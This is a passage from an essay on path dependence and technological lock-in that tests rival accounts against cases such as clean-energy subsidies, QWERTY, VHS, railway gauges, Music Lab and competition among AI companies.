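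Suppose clean machines start out half as productive as dirty ones. The higher price of the clean input doubles the relative reward for clean research, but the lack of past knowledge halves it, so the two effects cancel. The smaller market then cuts the reward to 0.5^(4/3), or about 40%, of the reward for dirty research. Every scientist therefore works on dirty machines, which improve by 2% a year, while clean machines don't improve. A large enough subsidy for clean research reverses this. The table shows what clean research would pay relative to dirty research if the subsidy ended at a given time.

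| Year | Without a subsidy | After a subsidy from year 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| 35 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 45 | 0.12 | 1.30 |

The subsidy must initially multiply the profit from clean research by about 2.5. After roughly 35 years the government can withdraw it, and scientists will keep working on clean machines because it is more profitable. If the government stops after 20 years, they go back to dirty machines and the gap widens again. If the government starts ten years late, the subsidy must multiply the profit by 3.3 and continue for 45 years.

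Research can shift permanently in this way whenever ε is above 1, but pollution may still grow, because clean progress makes the economy richer and a richer economy may use more of both inputs. With α at 1/3, production of the dirty input stops growing only if ε is at least 1.5. At 1.2 it would still grow by about 0.4% a year, so the government would have to keep intervening. If ε is below 1, as with inputs that people need to use together, research shifts towards whichever input is behind, and a temporary subsidy has no lasting effect. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous (2022), in *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, report estimates of 2 to 3 for clean and dirty energy in general and above 3 for electricity, which support the more hopeful case where dirty production stops growing.

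A carbon tax also discourages dirty research, but Acemoglu and colleagues recommend combining it with a research subsidy, because inventors do not profit from what others later build on their work and most of the benefit of early clean inventions comes later. In one calculation with ε at 10, a government relying on the tax alone would at first have to set it 40 times higher than if it also used the subsidy.

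The market can sometimes switch from dirty to clean technology without a government. If the dirty input depends on a resource that is running out, the resource's rising price makes clean research more profitable. Defenders of self-correcting competition expect this negative feedback, but it is weak for coal, which is plentiful. The model assumes a single government, so it does not cover what happens when countries disagree.

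### Fuel prices and car patents

In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) looked for the same pattern in the car industry. They followed 3,412 firms and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005, counting only inventions patented in the United States, Europe and Japan. They classified patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and those on internal combustion engines as dirty.

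To separate the effect of fuel prices from everything else that changed over those years, Aghion and colleagues calculated a different fuel price for each firm, based on the countries where it had sought patents before 1986 and the size of those countries' economies. A rise in German fuel tax, for example, counted for more for a firm that had patented mainly in Germany. They could then compare how firms facing different prices responded in the same year.

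A 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. Firms with a 10% larger stock of dirty patents also filed over 5% more new dirty patents but only 1.4% more clean ones. In a simulation with fuel prices fixed at their 2005 level, the world's stock of clean patents overtook the dirty stock only well after 2030. A permanent price rise of 40% brought this forward to 2020. The same price rise achieved much less when Aghion and colleagues removed the effect of accumulating knowledge from the simulation, so the feedback that had favoured the petrol engine would also have strengthened a policy against it.

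Two results fit the theory less well. Government spending on clean transport research had no measurable effect on patents, although research subsidies are central to the model. And when Aghion and colleagues used only data from 1991 onward, they still found a link between higher fuel prices and more clean patents with their preferred method, but not with two other statistical methods, so the link is less certain than the headline figures suggest.

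Evidence that rules direct technology does not establish that anyone intended the direction it took. Many governments, for example, tax fuel mainly to raise money. If fuel taxes changed what engineers worked on, part of that change was unintended, even though legislatures set the taxes deliberately.

### Setting off feedback on purpose

Solar power is a clearer case of deliberate choice. Germany's Renewable Energy Sources Act of 2000 required grid companies to buy solar electricity at about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, far above the price of ordinary electricity. The guaranteed rate for new installations fell by 5% a year from 2002, which pressured manufacturers to cut costs.

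The law relied on learning by doing. Over several decades, the price of solar panels had fallen by roughly 20% each time the total capacity ever produced doubled. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price by almost 90%. Guaranteed sales sped up the doublings, and cheaper panels then attracted more buyers. Japan had already subsidised rooftop panels in the 1990s, and Chinese firms later built huge factories, at first largely to supply Europe. The cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by almost 90% between 2009 and 2019.

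Solar panels might eventually have become cheap without these policies, since satellites and remote buildings already used them, but those markets were small. The German law's supporters got the cheap technology they wanted, but not everything they had hoped for. German households paid for the early panels through their electricity bills, and Chinese competition drove much of the German industry out of business. Q-Cells, once the world's largest maker of solar cells, filed for insolvency in 2012.

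### Restraint without a ruler

Parliament could impose its rules on the potters, but people can sometimes restrain themselves without such an authority. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the American political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that shared fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation water. At Alanya in Turkey, fishers had fought over the best places to set their nets. In the 1970s they began to draw lots for places each September and move one place along every day, so that everyone had a turn at the best ones. Anyone who fished out of turn would meet the boat assigned to that place.

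Ostrom found that arrangements for managing a shared resource lasted when it was clear who could use the resource, the rules suited local conditions, and most of the people affected could help change them. The users also needed to watch for cheating, punish first offences lightly and repeated ones more severely, and settle disputes cheaply. Governments had to leave them free to organise, and larger systems worked best as groups of smaller ones.

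The helmet game shows why monitoring matters. A team gains 1 point by playing bareheaded, whatever its opponents do. If the league catches one offence in four, it needs a penalty of more than 4 points to remove the temptation. Many of the fines Ostrom found were lower than this reasoning would require. She argued that people often keep a rule as long as they can see others keeping it, so monitoring reassures them as well as deterring cheats.

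The most successful cases Ostrom studied involved between 50 and 15,000 people who depended heavily on a resource within one country. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating AI as a commons. Ostrom's conditions would then require that AI developers be able to check one another's work and that people harmed by AI have a say in the rules.

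### When societies push back

The economic historian Karl Polanyi argued in *The Great Transformation* (1944) that markets provoke their own regulation. He thought that treating labour and land as ordinary goods damages communities, because workers, unlike unsold goods, cannot be stored until wages recover. Those who suffer then demand protection. Polanyi called the spread of markets and the reaction against it a "double movement". He also denied that free markets had arisen naturally, pointing to laws such as Britain's Poor Law of 1834, which pushed poor people into the labour market by making relief harsher.

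This is negative feedback through politics. Unlike the fall in the price of black cloth, it requires the people harmed to organise first. Polanyi noted that countries with very different governments had passed factory laws, which suggests that they were responding to a common problem. But such reactions are not always humane, and he counted fascism among them. People who lack political power, including those not yet born, also cannot easily start one. Proposed moratoria on building data centres may be a current example of such a reaction, though Schneier and Sanders think they neglect the underlying incentives.

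### Institutions under competition

The main objection to the institutional account is that people may have no more control over institutions than over technology. David criticised North for explaining institutions by the purposes they serve, since many outlive those purposes. The United States still has 12 regional Federal Reserve banks, partly because bankers in the main financial centres of 1913 influenced the law that created them.

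David compared an organisation's habits to equipment that improves with use. Members of an organisation learn particular roles and ways of passing on information, and each new rule has to fit the old ones. He concluded that institutions are generally less adaptable than technologies. A government that wants to redirect a technology may therefore first have to change institutions, which is even harder. David added that rigid institutions can collapse or be taken over by competing organisations, much as some states that did not adapt were absorbed by rivals.

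Schneier and Sanders partly concede the point about competition. They see China's freely available models as proof that a different political system produces different AI, but also as evidence that pledges to scale back AI use are futile. If foreign competition makes restraint futile, a country's choice of institutions can more easily change what kind of AI it builds than whether anyone builds AI.

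Still, the path dependence of institutions does not support determinism, because lasting institutions can keep countries on different courses, as they did with the electricity supplies of London and Chicago. The car-patent study depended on such differences. Aghion and colleagues would have had much less to compare if competition had forced every country to adopt the same fuel tax. Countries with high fuel taxes have kept them for decades without being displaced by rivals.

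A fuel tax is a fairly easy test of whether institutions can direct markets, because it does little to weaken a country against its rivals. A rule that sharply slows growth or gives up a decisive weapon is harder to keep unless rivals accept it too, as Tokugawa Japan discovered.

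## What each account predicts, and how the predictions can be tested

All five accounts can explain why petrol cars replaced steam cars, so this outcome is little help in choosing between them. An early lead may have grown, or petrol may have been cheaper to run. Makers who backed steam may have gone out of business, engineers may have followed efficiency wherever it led, or governments may have built the roads that petrol cars needed. The accounts differ more about what would have happened under different conditions.

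### Rival predictions

The table states each account in a fairly strong form. The lock-in column assumes strongly increasing returns.

| Observation | Lock-in | Self-correcting competition | Selection by competition | Autonomous technology or capital | Direction by institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History runs again from the same start | A different technology often wins | The better technology usually wins | Details differ, but similar competitive practices spread | Much the same technologies arrive in much the same order | The result differs if people choose different rules |
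| A leading participant withdraws | Large effect early, little effect later | A rival soon fills the gap | Rivals take over its share and carry on as before | A short delay at most | Little changes unless the rules change too |
| A government imposes a subsidy or ban and later lifts it | The effect lasts if the measure tipped the market | The effect fades | The effect fades, and a country with a costly ban loses ground meanwhile | A ban causes only a delay | The effect lasts if the measure created new skills or supporters |
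| A better alternative appears | It fails unless it is much better or users switch together | It wins if the gain exceeds the cost of switching | It wins if it helps adopters compete, whether or not they like it | It wins if it is more efficient, and people come to want it | It wins if the rules and powerful groups favour it |
| All participants say they want something else | Nothing changes until they switch together | Somebody sells it to them if they will pay | Those who act on the wish lose ground | Their wishes change to fit what exists | Change follows if they can organise and alter the rules |
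| Institutions differ between countries | Technology may differ, but it may also differ between countries with the same institutions | Results differ where rules block entry or leave harm unpriced | Institutions grow alike where rivalry is strong | Technology is much the same everywhere | Technology differs in line with the rules |

Most of the accounts predict that little changes when a leader withdraws from a mature market, so such cases are poor tests of which account is right. Their predictions differ much more about what would happen if the same competition were rerun from the start. In Arthur's worked example, technology A would win about 42 of 100 reruns and B the other 58, while a strict determinist expects the same winner every time. Defenders of self-correcting competition expect the same winner every time only if one technology is clearly better, so a mixed result between two equally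 good technologies would be consistent with their view.

The accounts also predict different effects from a temporary subsidy. In Arthur's example, A starts with a 5 in 12 chance of winning. If a subsidy makes every adopter choose A and ends after three adoptions, A leads by 3 and its chance rises to 8 in 12. If the subsidy ends after seven, A is certain to win. In the market for black cloth, by contrast, a subsidy lowers the price only while it lasts.

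An organiser could test participants who say they want something else by asking each to pledge to switch if 90% of the others also sign. If few sign, they probably do not want the alternative enough to switch. If enough sign and then stay with the alternative, they were locked in and only needed to coordinate. If enough sign but many then break their pledges, they face a collective action problem, like hockey teams that gain by taking their helmets off again. The pledge cannot detect Winner's reverse adaptation, because people whose wishes have already changed would not ask for anything different. To detect it, researchers would have to record what people wanted before the technology spread.

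Comparing countries can distinguish the selection account from the autonomous-technology account, because selection works only where there are rivals. If selection is what spreads technology, an isolated country should be able to refuse a useful technology for a long time, as Tokugawa Japan did, whereas isolation should make much less difference if technology advances by its own logic.

### Why the record of what happened is not enough

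Watching a market for longer may not reveal which account is right. Take the standard urn again, this time with one red ball and one blue. Each draw adds another ball of the colour drawn, so the chance of drawing red, red, blue is

1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12

Now replace the urn with a coin that has a red side and a blue side. It lands red with a fixed probability *p*, which nobody knows and which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. For a given *p*, the chance of red, red, blue is *p*²(1 − *p*), and the average over all values of *p* is

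∫₀¹ *p*²(1 − *p*) d*p* = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12

The two agree for every other sequence as well. In both, the probability of any sequence with *r* reds and *b* blues is *r*! *b*! / (*r* + *b* + 1)!. In the urn, the denominators run from 2 to *r* + *b* + 1, and the numerators run from 1 to *r* for the reds and from 1 to *b* for the blues. Averaging *p*^*r*(1 − *p*)^*b* over the possible coins gives the same fraction.

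After two reds, the urn holds three red balls and one blue, so the chance of another red is 3/4. Someone who has seen the coin land red twice should also put the chance at 3/4, because the coin probably favours red. The draws from the urn created red's advantage, whereas the tosses only revealed an advantage the coin already had. In a market, the urn corresponds to popularity that attracts more buyers, and the coin to hidden quality.

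Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2025) proved in *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* that reinforcement alone can reproduce any record of how people or products fare over time, even one that hidden differences produced. Statisticians already knew that hidden differences can produce the same patterns as reinforcement. Any mixture of the two can fit just as well. For example, one well-known model gives each scientist a fixed level of talent and closely fits citation records. Gelastopoulos and colleagues built another model that fits the same records equally well, in which all scientists start out equal and early luck makes later success more likely.

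If talent is fixed and the rest is luck, a scientist's more and less cited papers should appear in random order. Gelastopoulos and colleagues compared each paper with its author's median and found that more and less cited papers came in longer streaks than in any of 10,000 random reorderings. This result rules out the simple model of fixed talent and luck, but not one in which talent changes during a career.

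Measuring a product's quality separately from its popularity helps, as in the American fuel trial of 1901, but it cannot show how good the product would have become with more investment.

### Interventions and parallel worlds

Someone who can interfere with the urn and the coin can tell them apart. Putting two extra red balls in the urn at the start raises the average long-run share of red from 1/2 to 3/4, but writing two extra reds into the coin's record does not affect the coin. Repeating the process also distinguishes them, as long as the same coin is used each time. The table also includes an urn that Page used to represent negative feedback, in which each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour.

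| Process | Long-run share of red | Average gap between two long runs | Effect of two extra reds at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urn that adds the colour drawn | Anything from 0 to 1 | 1/3 | Average share rises to 3/4 |
| Coin with a hidden bias | Anything from 0 to 1 | 0 | None |
| Urn that adds the opposite colour | 1/2 | 0 | Fades away |

Music Lab, an online experiment, did this with 48 unfamiliar songs, dividing its participants among nine separate "worlds". In eight of them, people could see how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. The ninth showed no counts, so its downloads measured the songs' appeal without the influence of popularity. The same songs should succeed in all nine worlds if quality decides, but each of the eight should have its own hits if early luck decides. The hits differed, though quality still mattered. The design isolates the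 effect of visible popularity, but no song had an owner who could pay people to try it, so the experiment does not test Liebowitz and Margolis's main reply to Arthur.

Researchers can also assign early success at random. Van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues (2014) did this in *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics* to separate the effect of lucky breaks from that of hidden ability. People who received an arbitrary early success went on to do better than those who did not, but larger gifts did not help them more, according to Stony Brook University's *Study shows success breeds success*. This feedback is weaker than the urn's, where eight extra red balls would raise red's average share to 9/10.

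An experiment that finds no feedback may just be too small to detect it. In the original work, extra signatures had no significant effect on 200 online petitions. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues later posted 400 petitions that were much more alike and varied the number of added signatures more widely. This time, the more signatures the experimenters added to a petition, the more the public added.

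### Whether historical cases can prove an accident

Historians cannot assign early leads at random, so their cases are harder to interpret. Vergne, in *Chance and necessity revisited*, points out that it is almost impossible to prove from the historical record that an early event happened by chance. If the first twenty buyers all choose the same technology, that could be luck, but clever promotion is at least as likely. Vergne and Durand (2010), in *The Missing Link Between the Theory and Empirics of Path Dependence*, therefore recommend experiments, simulations and careful study of what could have happened differently, rather than more case histories.

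In a reply, Garud, Kumaraswamy and Karnøe object to treating early events as accidents. They argue that people deliberately manipulate self-reinforcing mechanisms, and that lock-in is only a temporary pause in a path people are still making. If they are right, an experiment that assigns early leads at random leaves out part of what matters in a real market, though it can still show whether a lead would last once somebody had it. A historian needs to show only that the cause of the lead was unrelated to the technology's quality, even if it was not pure chance.

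### When the first cause has vanished

If the cause of an early lead persists, it may be enough to explain the later success. Vergne argues that if the first buyers chose the QWERTY keyboard because it suited them best, and it still does, path dependence isn't needed to explain its success. A better test of path dependence is a case where the original advantage has disappeared.

Suppose a town grew up where travellers had to wait for a ferry, and a bridge replaced the ferry a century ago. Researchers could compare the town with places on the same river that never had a ferry but have similar soil, climate and roads. If the town has shrunk to their size, the ferry was sustaining it. If it is still much larger, something else now sustains it, perhaps the customers and employers that attract one another to any large town.

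The comparison fails if the ferry left some other advantage behind, such as a better harbour. Old buildings can also keep people in a place for decades without any increasing returns, because it is cheaper to keep using a house than to build one elsewhere. The evidence is stronger if people keep replacing the town's buildings after the first ones wear out, as railway companies replaced all of Stephenson's track but kept the gauge.

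### Whether a participant is replaceable

Claims that a technology would have come anyway imply that no particular inventor or company was needed. To test this, researchers need cases where one of them left for reasons unrelated to the technology, such as a sudden death. A company may drop a project because the idea is failing, and if its rivals then fail too, that would not be evidence of whether they could replace it. Researchers should also check whether a replacement did the same thing or took the work in another direction.

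How much one team's departure delays an invention depends on how many others are working on it. Suppose several teams work independently, and each would take ten years on average to succeed alone, with the same chance of success every year. Five teams would take 2 years on average, or 2.5 if one left. Two teams would take 5 years, or 10 if one left. If the only team left, the invention would not arrive at all. Evidence from a crowded field is therefore of little use for predicting what would happen in a field with two serious competitors.

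As with the supermarket queues, participants in a crowded field may be able to do together what none can do alone. If one of the five teams left, the invention would be delayed by only six months, but if all five agreed to stop, they could prevent it for as long as they kept to the agreement and nobody else began.

### When an inevitability claim can fail

Drago says the Mechanize essay is unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could count against it. One objection is that if any delay is allowed, a determinist can explain every missing technology as late. People in ancient Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but did not use carts, although the Maya built paved causeways, one more than sixty miles long. A determinist can answer that wheeled transport did come to Mexico eventually. The Spanish conquest also ended Mesoamerica's independent development, so nobody can know how much longer carts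 would have taken.

Drago also objects that defenders can decide afterwards which technologies mattered. If a government speeds up a technology's development, as the United States did with the moon landings, defenders can say the technology offered no decisive advantage. They can say the same about any technology that people could have developed but did not.

Barnett and colleagues do limit their claim to technologies with quick and overwhelming advantages. The absence of human cloning therefore doesn't contradict it, because cloning would take decades to make a country more competitive. They also give one example of a delay, estimating that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. But they do not say how large an advantage must be, or how many years without the technology would prove them wrong.

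A testable version would settle these matters in advance. One version might be that if a technology's prerequisites exist, and experts expect it to raise its users' output by at least 20% within five years, somebody will put it to use within ten years. The experts would have to judge the advantage before anyone knew whether the technology had succeeded. Researchers would also need a list that includes technologies nobody built, which histories of invention tend to leave out. If the claim is that 95% of such technologies arrive on time, and five out of twenty do not, that is strong evidence against it, because five or more failures would occur by chance only about once in 400 trials if the claim were true.

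Proponents of the claim should also state what they assume about cooperation. If societies can learn to coordinate, as Kulveit argued, a prediction might hold only while states cannot enforce agreements with one another. A ban that failed under those conditions would support the claim, but it would not show that a ban must fail when states can enforce agreements. And if restraint can delay a technology but not prevent it, the useful prediction is how long the delay will be, since a fifty-year delay would matter a great deal to most people alive today.

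Lock-in claims should also specify how long the lock-in is supposed to last. Page cites a theorem that a process's starting point makes no difference in the long run if the process has a finite number of states, fixed rules and some route from every state to every other. Suppose two technologies compete, and each year there is a 1% chance that the less popular one displaces the leader. The original leader has a 91% chance of being ahead after 10 years, but only 57% after 100 and almost exactly 50% after 300. A historian would probably call the market locked in after studying the first decade, but not after studying all three centuries.

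## How often markets lock in to a worse technology

Nobody has counted how often markets settle on a worse technology. Economists have mostly argued over a few cases chosen because they looked like mistakes, so these cases can't show how common the problem is in markets generally. A case's fame also doesn't show that the evidence for it is good. Fourie's *Testing for path dependence in economic history publications* reports that scholars cite the article that made the typewriter keyboard the standard example several times as often as its best-known critique. The cases can still show whether such lock-in happens and how much it costs.

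### The QWERTY keyboard

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced the standard keyboard to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. On his machine, metal bars hit the paper from below, where the typist could not see them, and tended to jam when two moved in quick succession. Sholes rearranged an alphabetical keyboard to reduce the jams, and the arms maker Remington began selling the machine in the 1870s. The United States still had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s.

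In David's account, touch typing led the market to settle on QWERTY. It appeared late in the 1880s, and its teachers used Remington's QWERTY keyboard from the start. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, and learners chose the keyboard that most offices had. Typists were expensive to retrain, but manufacturers could rearrange keys cheaply, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY too. By then, newer mechanisms had removed much of the original reason for the layout. David concluded that the industry had standardised "on the wrong system".

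As evidence that QWERTY was the wrong standard, David cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the keyboard layout August Dvorak patented in the 1930s paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis disputed that evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found a copy of the Navy report, and their shorter account, *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), compares it with a later government trial.

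| | US Navy, 1944 | General Services Administration, 1956 |
|---|---|---|
| Typists who switched to Dvorak | 14, for 83 hours | 10, for four hours a day |
| Their result | Speed rose 75%, from 32 to 56 words a minute | Took more than 25 days to regain their old speed |
| Typists who had more QWERTY training | 18 | 10, matched in skill with the Dvorak group |
| Their result | Speed rose 28%, from 29 words a minute | Improved faster than the Dvorak group in further training |

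The Navy trial is very weak evidence. Nobody recorded how the Navy chose the typists. The experimenters compared the Dvorak group's first and last tests, but for the QWERTY group they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that the averaging at the start alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain almost in half. Dvorak, who owned the patent and was then a naval officer, apparently ran the trial himself. If retraining had paid for itself in ten days, the return would have been about 2,200% a year, which employers with large typing pools are unlikely to have ignored.

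The 1956 trial was better controlled, but it had only 20 typists. According to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, Dvorak's supporters also complain that Earle Strong, who ran the trial, had publicly opposed new keyboards beforehand. Strong wanted to know whether the government should retrain typists who already knew QWERTY. He did not test beginners, so his trial cannot show whether people would have been better off if everyone had learned another layout from the start.

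Later estimates of Dvorak's advantage are modest. Puffert reports that the ergonomic studies Liebowitz and Margolis cited put it at 2% to 6% at most, while the design expert Donald Norman put it at about 10%. If retraining takes 100 hours, roughly as in 1956, a full-time typist who types for 1,000 hours a year would recover that time in one year with a 10% saving and in five years with a 2% saving. Someone who types for only 200 hours a year would need 25 years with a 2% saving. Whether switching saves time overall therefore depends on differences too small for a trial with 20 typists to measure. Beginners could benefit from even a small advantage, and most computers now let them change the layout in the settings, but few do.

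QWERTY was also a better design than the popular story suggests. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, report a test using the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*. On an early Remington, QWERTY would have brought neighbouring typebars together 146 times, compared with 2,358 for Dvorak's layout. They conclude that QWERTY was no accident of history. Yet Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, had read similar tests as strong support for David. The layout was clearly deliberate, but its survival could still be path dependent if it lasted after the jamming problem had mostly gone.

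Liebowitz and Margolis showed that QWERTY had serious competition. In 1889 Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different layout. A few months earlier, Remington's champion had won a contest with 95.8 words a minute. But Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis did not address David's claim about who taught touch typing and on which keyboard. The evidence fits first-degree path dependence, which does no harm, or a small second-degree loss, which nobody could have foreseen. Nobody has shown a third-degree error, which people could have avoided or could now profitably correct.

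### Video recorders

Arthur suggested that VHS video recorders beat Sony's Betamax through luck and positive feedback, even though Betamax may have been better. Liebowitz and Margolis instead attribute VHS's success to its longer recording time. Sony had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but its paperback-sized cassette at first held one hour of video. Its rivals JVC and Matsushita chose a larger cassette with room for more tape. When RCA began selling VHS recorders there in 1977, they could record for four hours and Betamax for two, which was too short for a football game. By mid-1979 VHS was outselling Betamax by more than two to one in the United States, and by 1983 Betamax's world share had fallen to 12%.

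Betamax's picture was not clearly better either. In four reviews, *Consumer Reports* preferred VHS twice and Betamax once, and found no difference in the other.

Feedback still affected the outcome. Rental shops stocked more films in the format that more people owned, which helps explain why Betamax vanished instead of keeping a small share. But VHS was well ahead before film rental became important. The case is first-degree path dependence at most. It shows that a product with a feature buyers want can overtake an established leader even in a market with strong network effects.

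### Railway gauges and coal wagons

Railways provide better evidence of loss. Puffert argues that using many different gauges has cost more than the narrowness of Stephenson's gauge. North America had six gauges in wide use by the 1870s because many early companies built lines for local traffic and did not expect trains to run across the continent. This is second-degree path dependence, since the builders could not have known what later traffic would need.

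Railway companies could sometimes agree to change gauge together. In 1886 railways in the American South moved one rail inwards on more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days. Spain still has a separate gauge on most of its network, and the estimated $5 billion cost of converting it has put governments off. Wherever a region has replaced several gauges with one, it has chosen one of the earliest.

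The best candidate for a third-degree error is a less famous case, the small, old-fashioned wagons in which British railways carried coal until the middle of the twentieth century. Collieries owned many of them. Puffert cites the economic historian Peter Scott, who estimated that larger wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24% a year. But a railway would have saved little until most of the wagons had been replaced, and the law required it either to carry the old ones at fixed rates or to compensate their owners.

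The small wagons disappeared after the government nationalised the mines and railways in the 1940s. Scott did not estimate what it would have cost to change the law sooner, so even this case is not certain. It also supports the institutional account as much as Arthur's, because regulations that once protected wagon owners from the railways later kept the wagons in use.

### Nuclear reactors

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argued that this design became dominant largely because the US Navy had developed it early for submarines, although engineers considered other designs better. During the Cold War, the American government wanted to demonstrate peaceful nuclear power quickly, and each light-water plant then gave engineers more experience with the design.

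The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) offers a simpler explanation: light-water reactors were the most economical and reliable in government experiments and demonstration plants, while heavy-water, sodium-graphite and other designs failed there. Both explanations can be true, because light-water reactors had years of naval development before those trials. American utilities bought all their commercial reactors between 1963 and 1975, which left little time to learn from one generation before ordering the next.

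If light water reactors are worse, this is probably a second-degree case. But as with steam cars, nobody can know how good the alternatives would have become. Liebowitz and Margolis call such claims "hypothetical path dependence" and say that no evidence could prove or disprove them. The reactor case is also a poor test of markets, since governments paid for much of the early work and chose what to build.

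### Music markets and platform markets

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can run the same market more than once. The sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published the Music Lab results in 2006. They had 14,341 participants, mostly from a website for teenagers. Each participant joined one of two experiments, and each experiment was divided into the nine worlds described earlier. The first experiment arranged the songs randomly, and the second put the most downloaded song first.

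Showing the counts made success more unequal and less predictable, especially in the second experiment. 52metro's song "Lockdown" came 26th of 48 when listeners could not see the counts. When they could, it came first in one world and 40th in another. One of the five most appealing songs had only about a 50% chance of finishing in the top five. Still, the best songs rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well.

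In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts reversed the download counts, so that the least popular songs appeared the most popular. For most songs the false popularity partly became real, but the very best ones recovered in the long run. The false counts also reduced the total number of downloads.

The economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan got a different result in the laboratory in 2009. Participants chose between platforms whose value depended on who else joined, and the groups did not stay with the inferior one. Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger of QWERTY-like outcomes lies "more in the minds of theorists than in the reality of the marketplace" (quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys*, 2021).

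These results are compatible because the two markets differed. Music Lab participants took part once and used the counts to decide what to listen to. A wrongly popular song did each listener little harm, and nobody had reason to organise a move to a better one. In a platform experiment, people can see which platform would pay them more if everyone joined it, and they can try again in the next round.

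Small groups can escape lock-in, as an invented example shows. Suppose four people each earn 5 points a round when all of them use the old platform and 8 when all use the better one, and that anyone alone on a platform earns nothing. The first to move loses 5 points in that round. If the others follow and ten rounds remain, the first mover gains 3 points in each, or 30 in total. If they do not, the mover can go back. Moving is therefore worthwhile if the others have more than a one in six chance of following. Among a million strangers, nobody would notice one person's move, so the chance would be close to zero.

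In the laboratory, larger groups have become stuck on a worse outcome. In an experiment published in 1990, John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil had people choose a number from 1 to 7. Each person earned more when the lowest number in the group was high, but lost a little for choosing above it. Everyone earned $1.30 a round if all chose 7 and $0.70 if all chose 1. Within a few rounds, every group of 14 to 16 had someone choosing 1, while most pairs who stayed together reached 7. Coordinating is harder in this game than in most markets because one cautious person lowers everyone's earnings, but Hossain and Morgan's result may not extend to large groups.

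### Portage towns and bombed cities

Cities offer many more cases than keyboards do. In a 2012 study, Hoyt Bleakley and Jeffrey Lin looked at places in the United States where rapids once forced boatmen to carry their goods overland. Many of these portages lay on the fall line, where rivers drop towards the Atlantic coastal plain, and some grew into cities such as Richmond, Virginia. Canals and railways made portage obsolete in the nineteenth century, and the falls later lost their value for powering mills.

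Bleakley and Lin compared portage sites with other places along the same rivers and along the fall line, which is close to the comparison of ferry towns suggested earlier. The portage sites are still more densely populated, and their advantage did not fade during the twentieth century. The advantage has outlasted the original buildings, so the best explanation is that people and firms gain from being near one another. This is evidence of path dependence, but it does not show that the cities are in worse places than they might have been.

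Japanese cities seem to be evidence against lock-in. American bombing in the Second World War hit 66 of them and destroyed almost half of their buildings. Donald Davis and David Weinstein found in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002) that most regained their former rank by size within about 15 years. Even Hiroshima and Nagasaki returned to their earlier growth paths. Davis and Weinstein took this as evidence that lasting advantages of location, such as harbours and flat land, largely determine where cities grow.

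Lock-in could produce the same recovery. Bombs destroyed houses, but survivors still owned the land and had reason to expect their neighbours and employers to return. In Arthur's model, a technology that loses part of its lead regains it unless the loss is large enough to make newcomers choose its rival. The bombing therefore shows that city sizes recover from a severe temporary shock, but not whether geography or expectations restored them.

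A longer shock, the division of Germany, did have a lasting effect. Berlin had the country's busiest airport before the war, but division shifted the main hub to Frankfurt. Stephen Redding, Daniel Sturm and Nikolaus Wolf reported in 2011 that the hub showed no sign of moving back after reunification in 1990. Airlines had four decades to build their networks around Frankfurt, and an airline gains a great deal from using the same hub for its connecting flights.

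### Competition among AI companies

AI companies have changed places too often for the early leader to have locked in the market. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022 and had a large head start. In *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, the research group Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on an index that combines many benchmarks, beating the record of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Within about a week, a new OpenAI model had roughly matched Claude's score.

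Prices have also fallen, as the self-correcting account predicts. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, the price of using a model as capable as GPT-3.5 fell by a factor of more than 280 between November 2022 and October 2024. Buyers who do not need the best model can save even more. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, reported in November 2026 that Meta's Muse Ember scored 36 on its index, compared with 44 for Meta's Muse Wonder, but cost about a fiftieth as much per task.

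The Record reported in November 2026 that the Republican chairs of two House committees had named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the American companies adopting Chinese AI models. Companies can download these models, adapt them and run them on their own computers. The chairs warned that removing the models later would take years. If that is right, the models are easier to adopt than to remove, which is how lock-in begins.

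An earlier survey suggests that many customers stay with their supplier. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found in 2025 that only 11% of the business teams it asked had changed suppliers in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Yet Menlo also estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending fell from 50% in 2023 to about 25% in mid-2025. This fits well with Liebowitz and Margolis's argument that growth weakens lock-in, because a leader in a fast-growing market can lose its position mainly when new customers choose other suppliers.

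### Chips and the transformer

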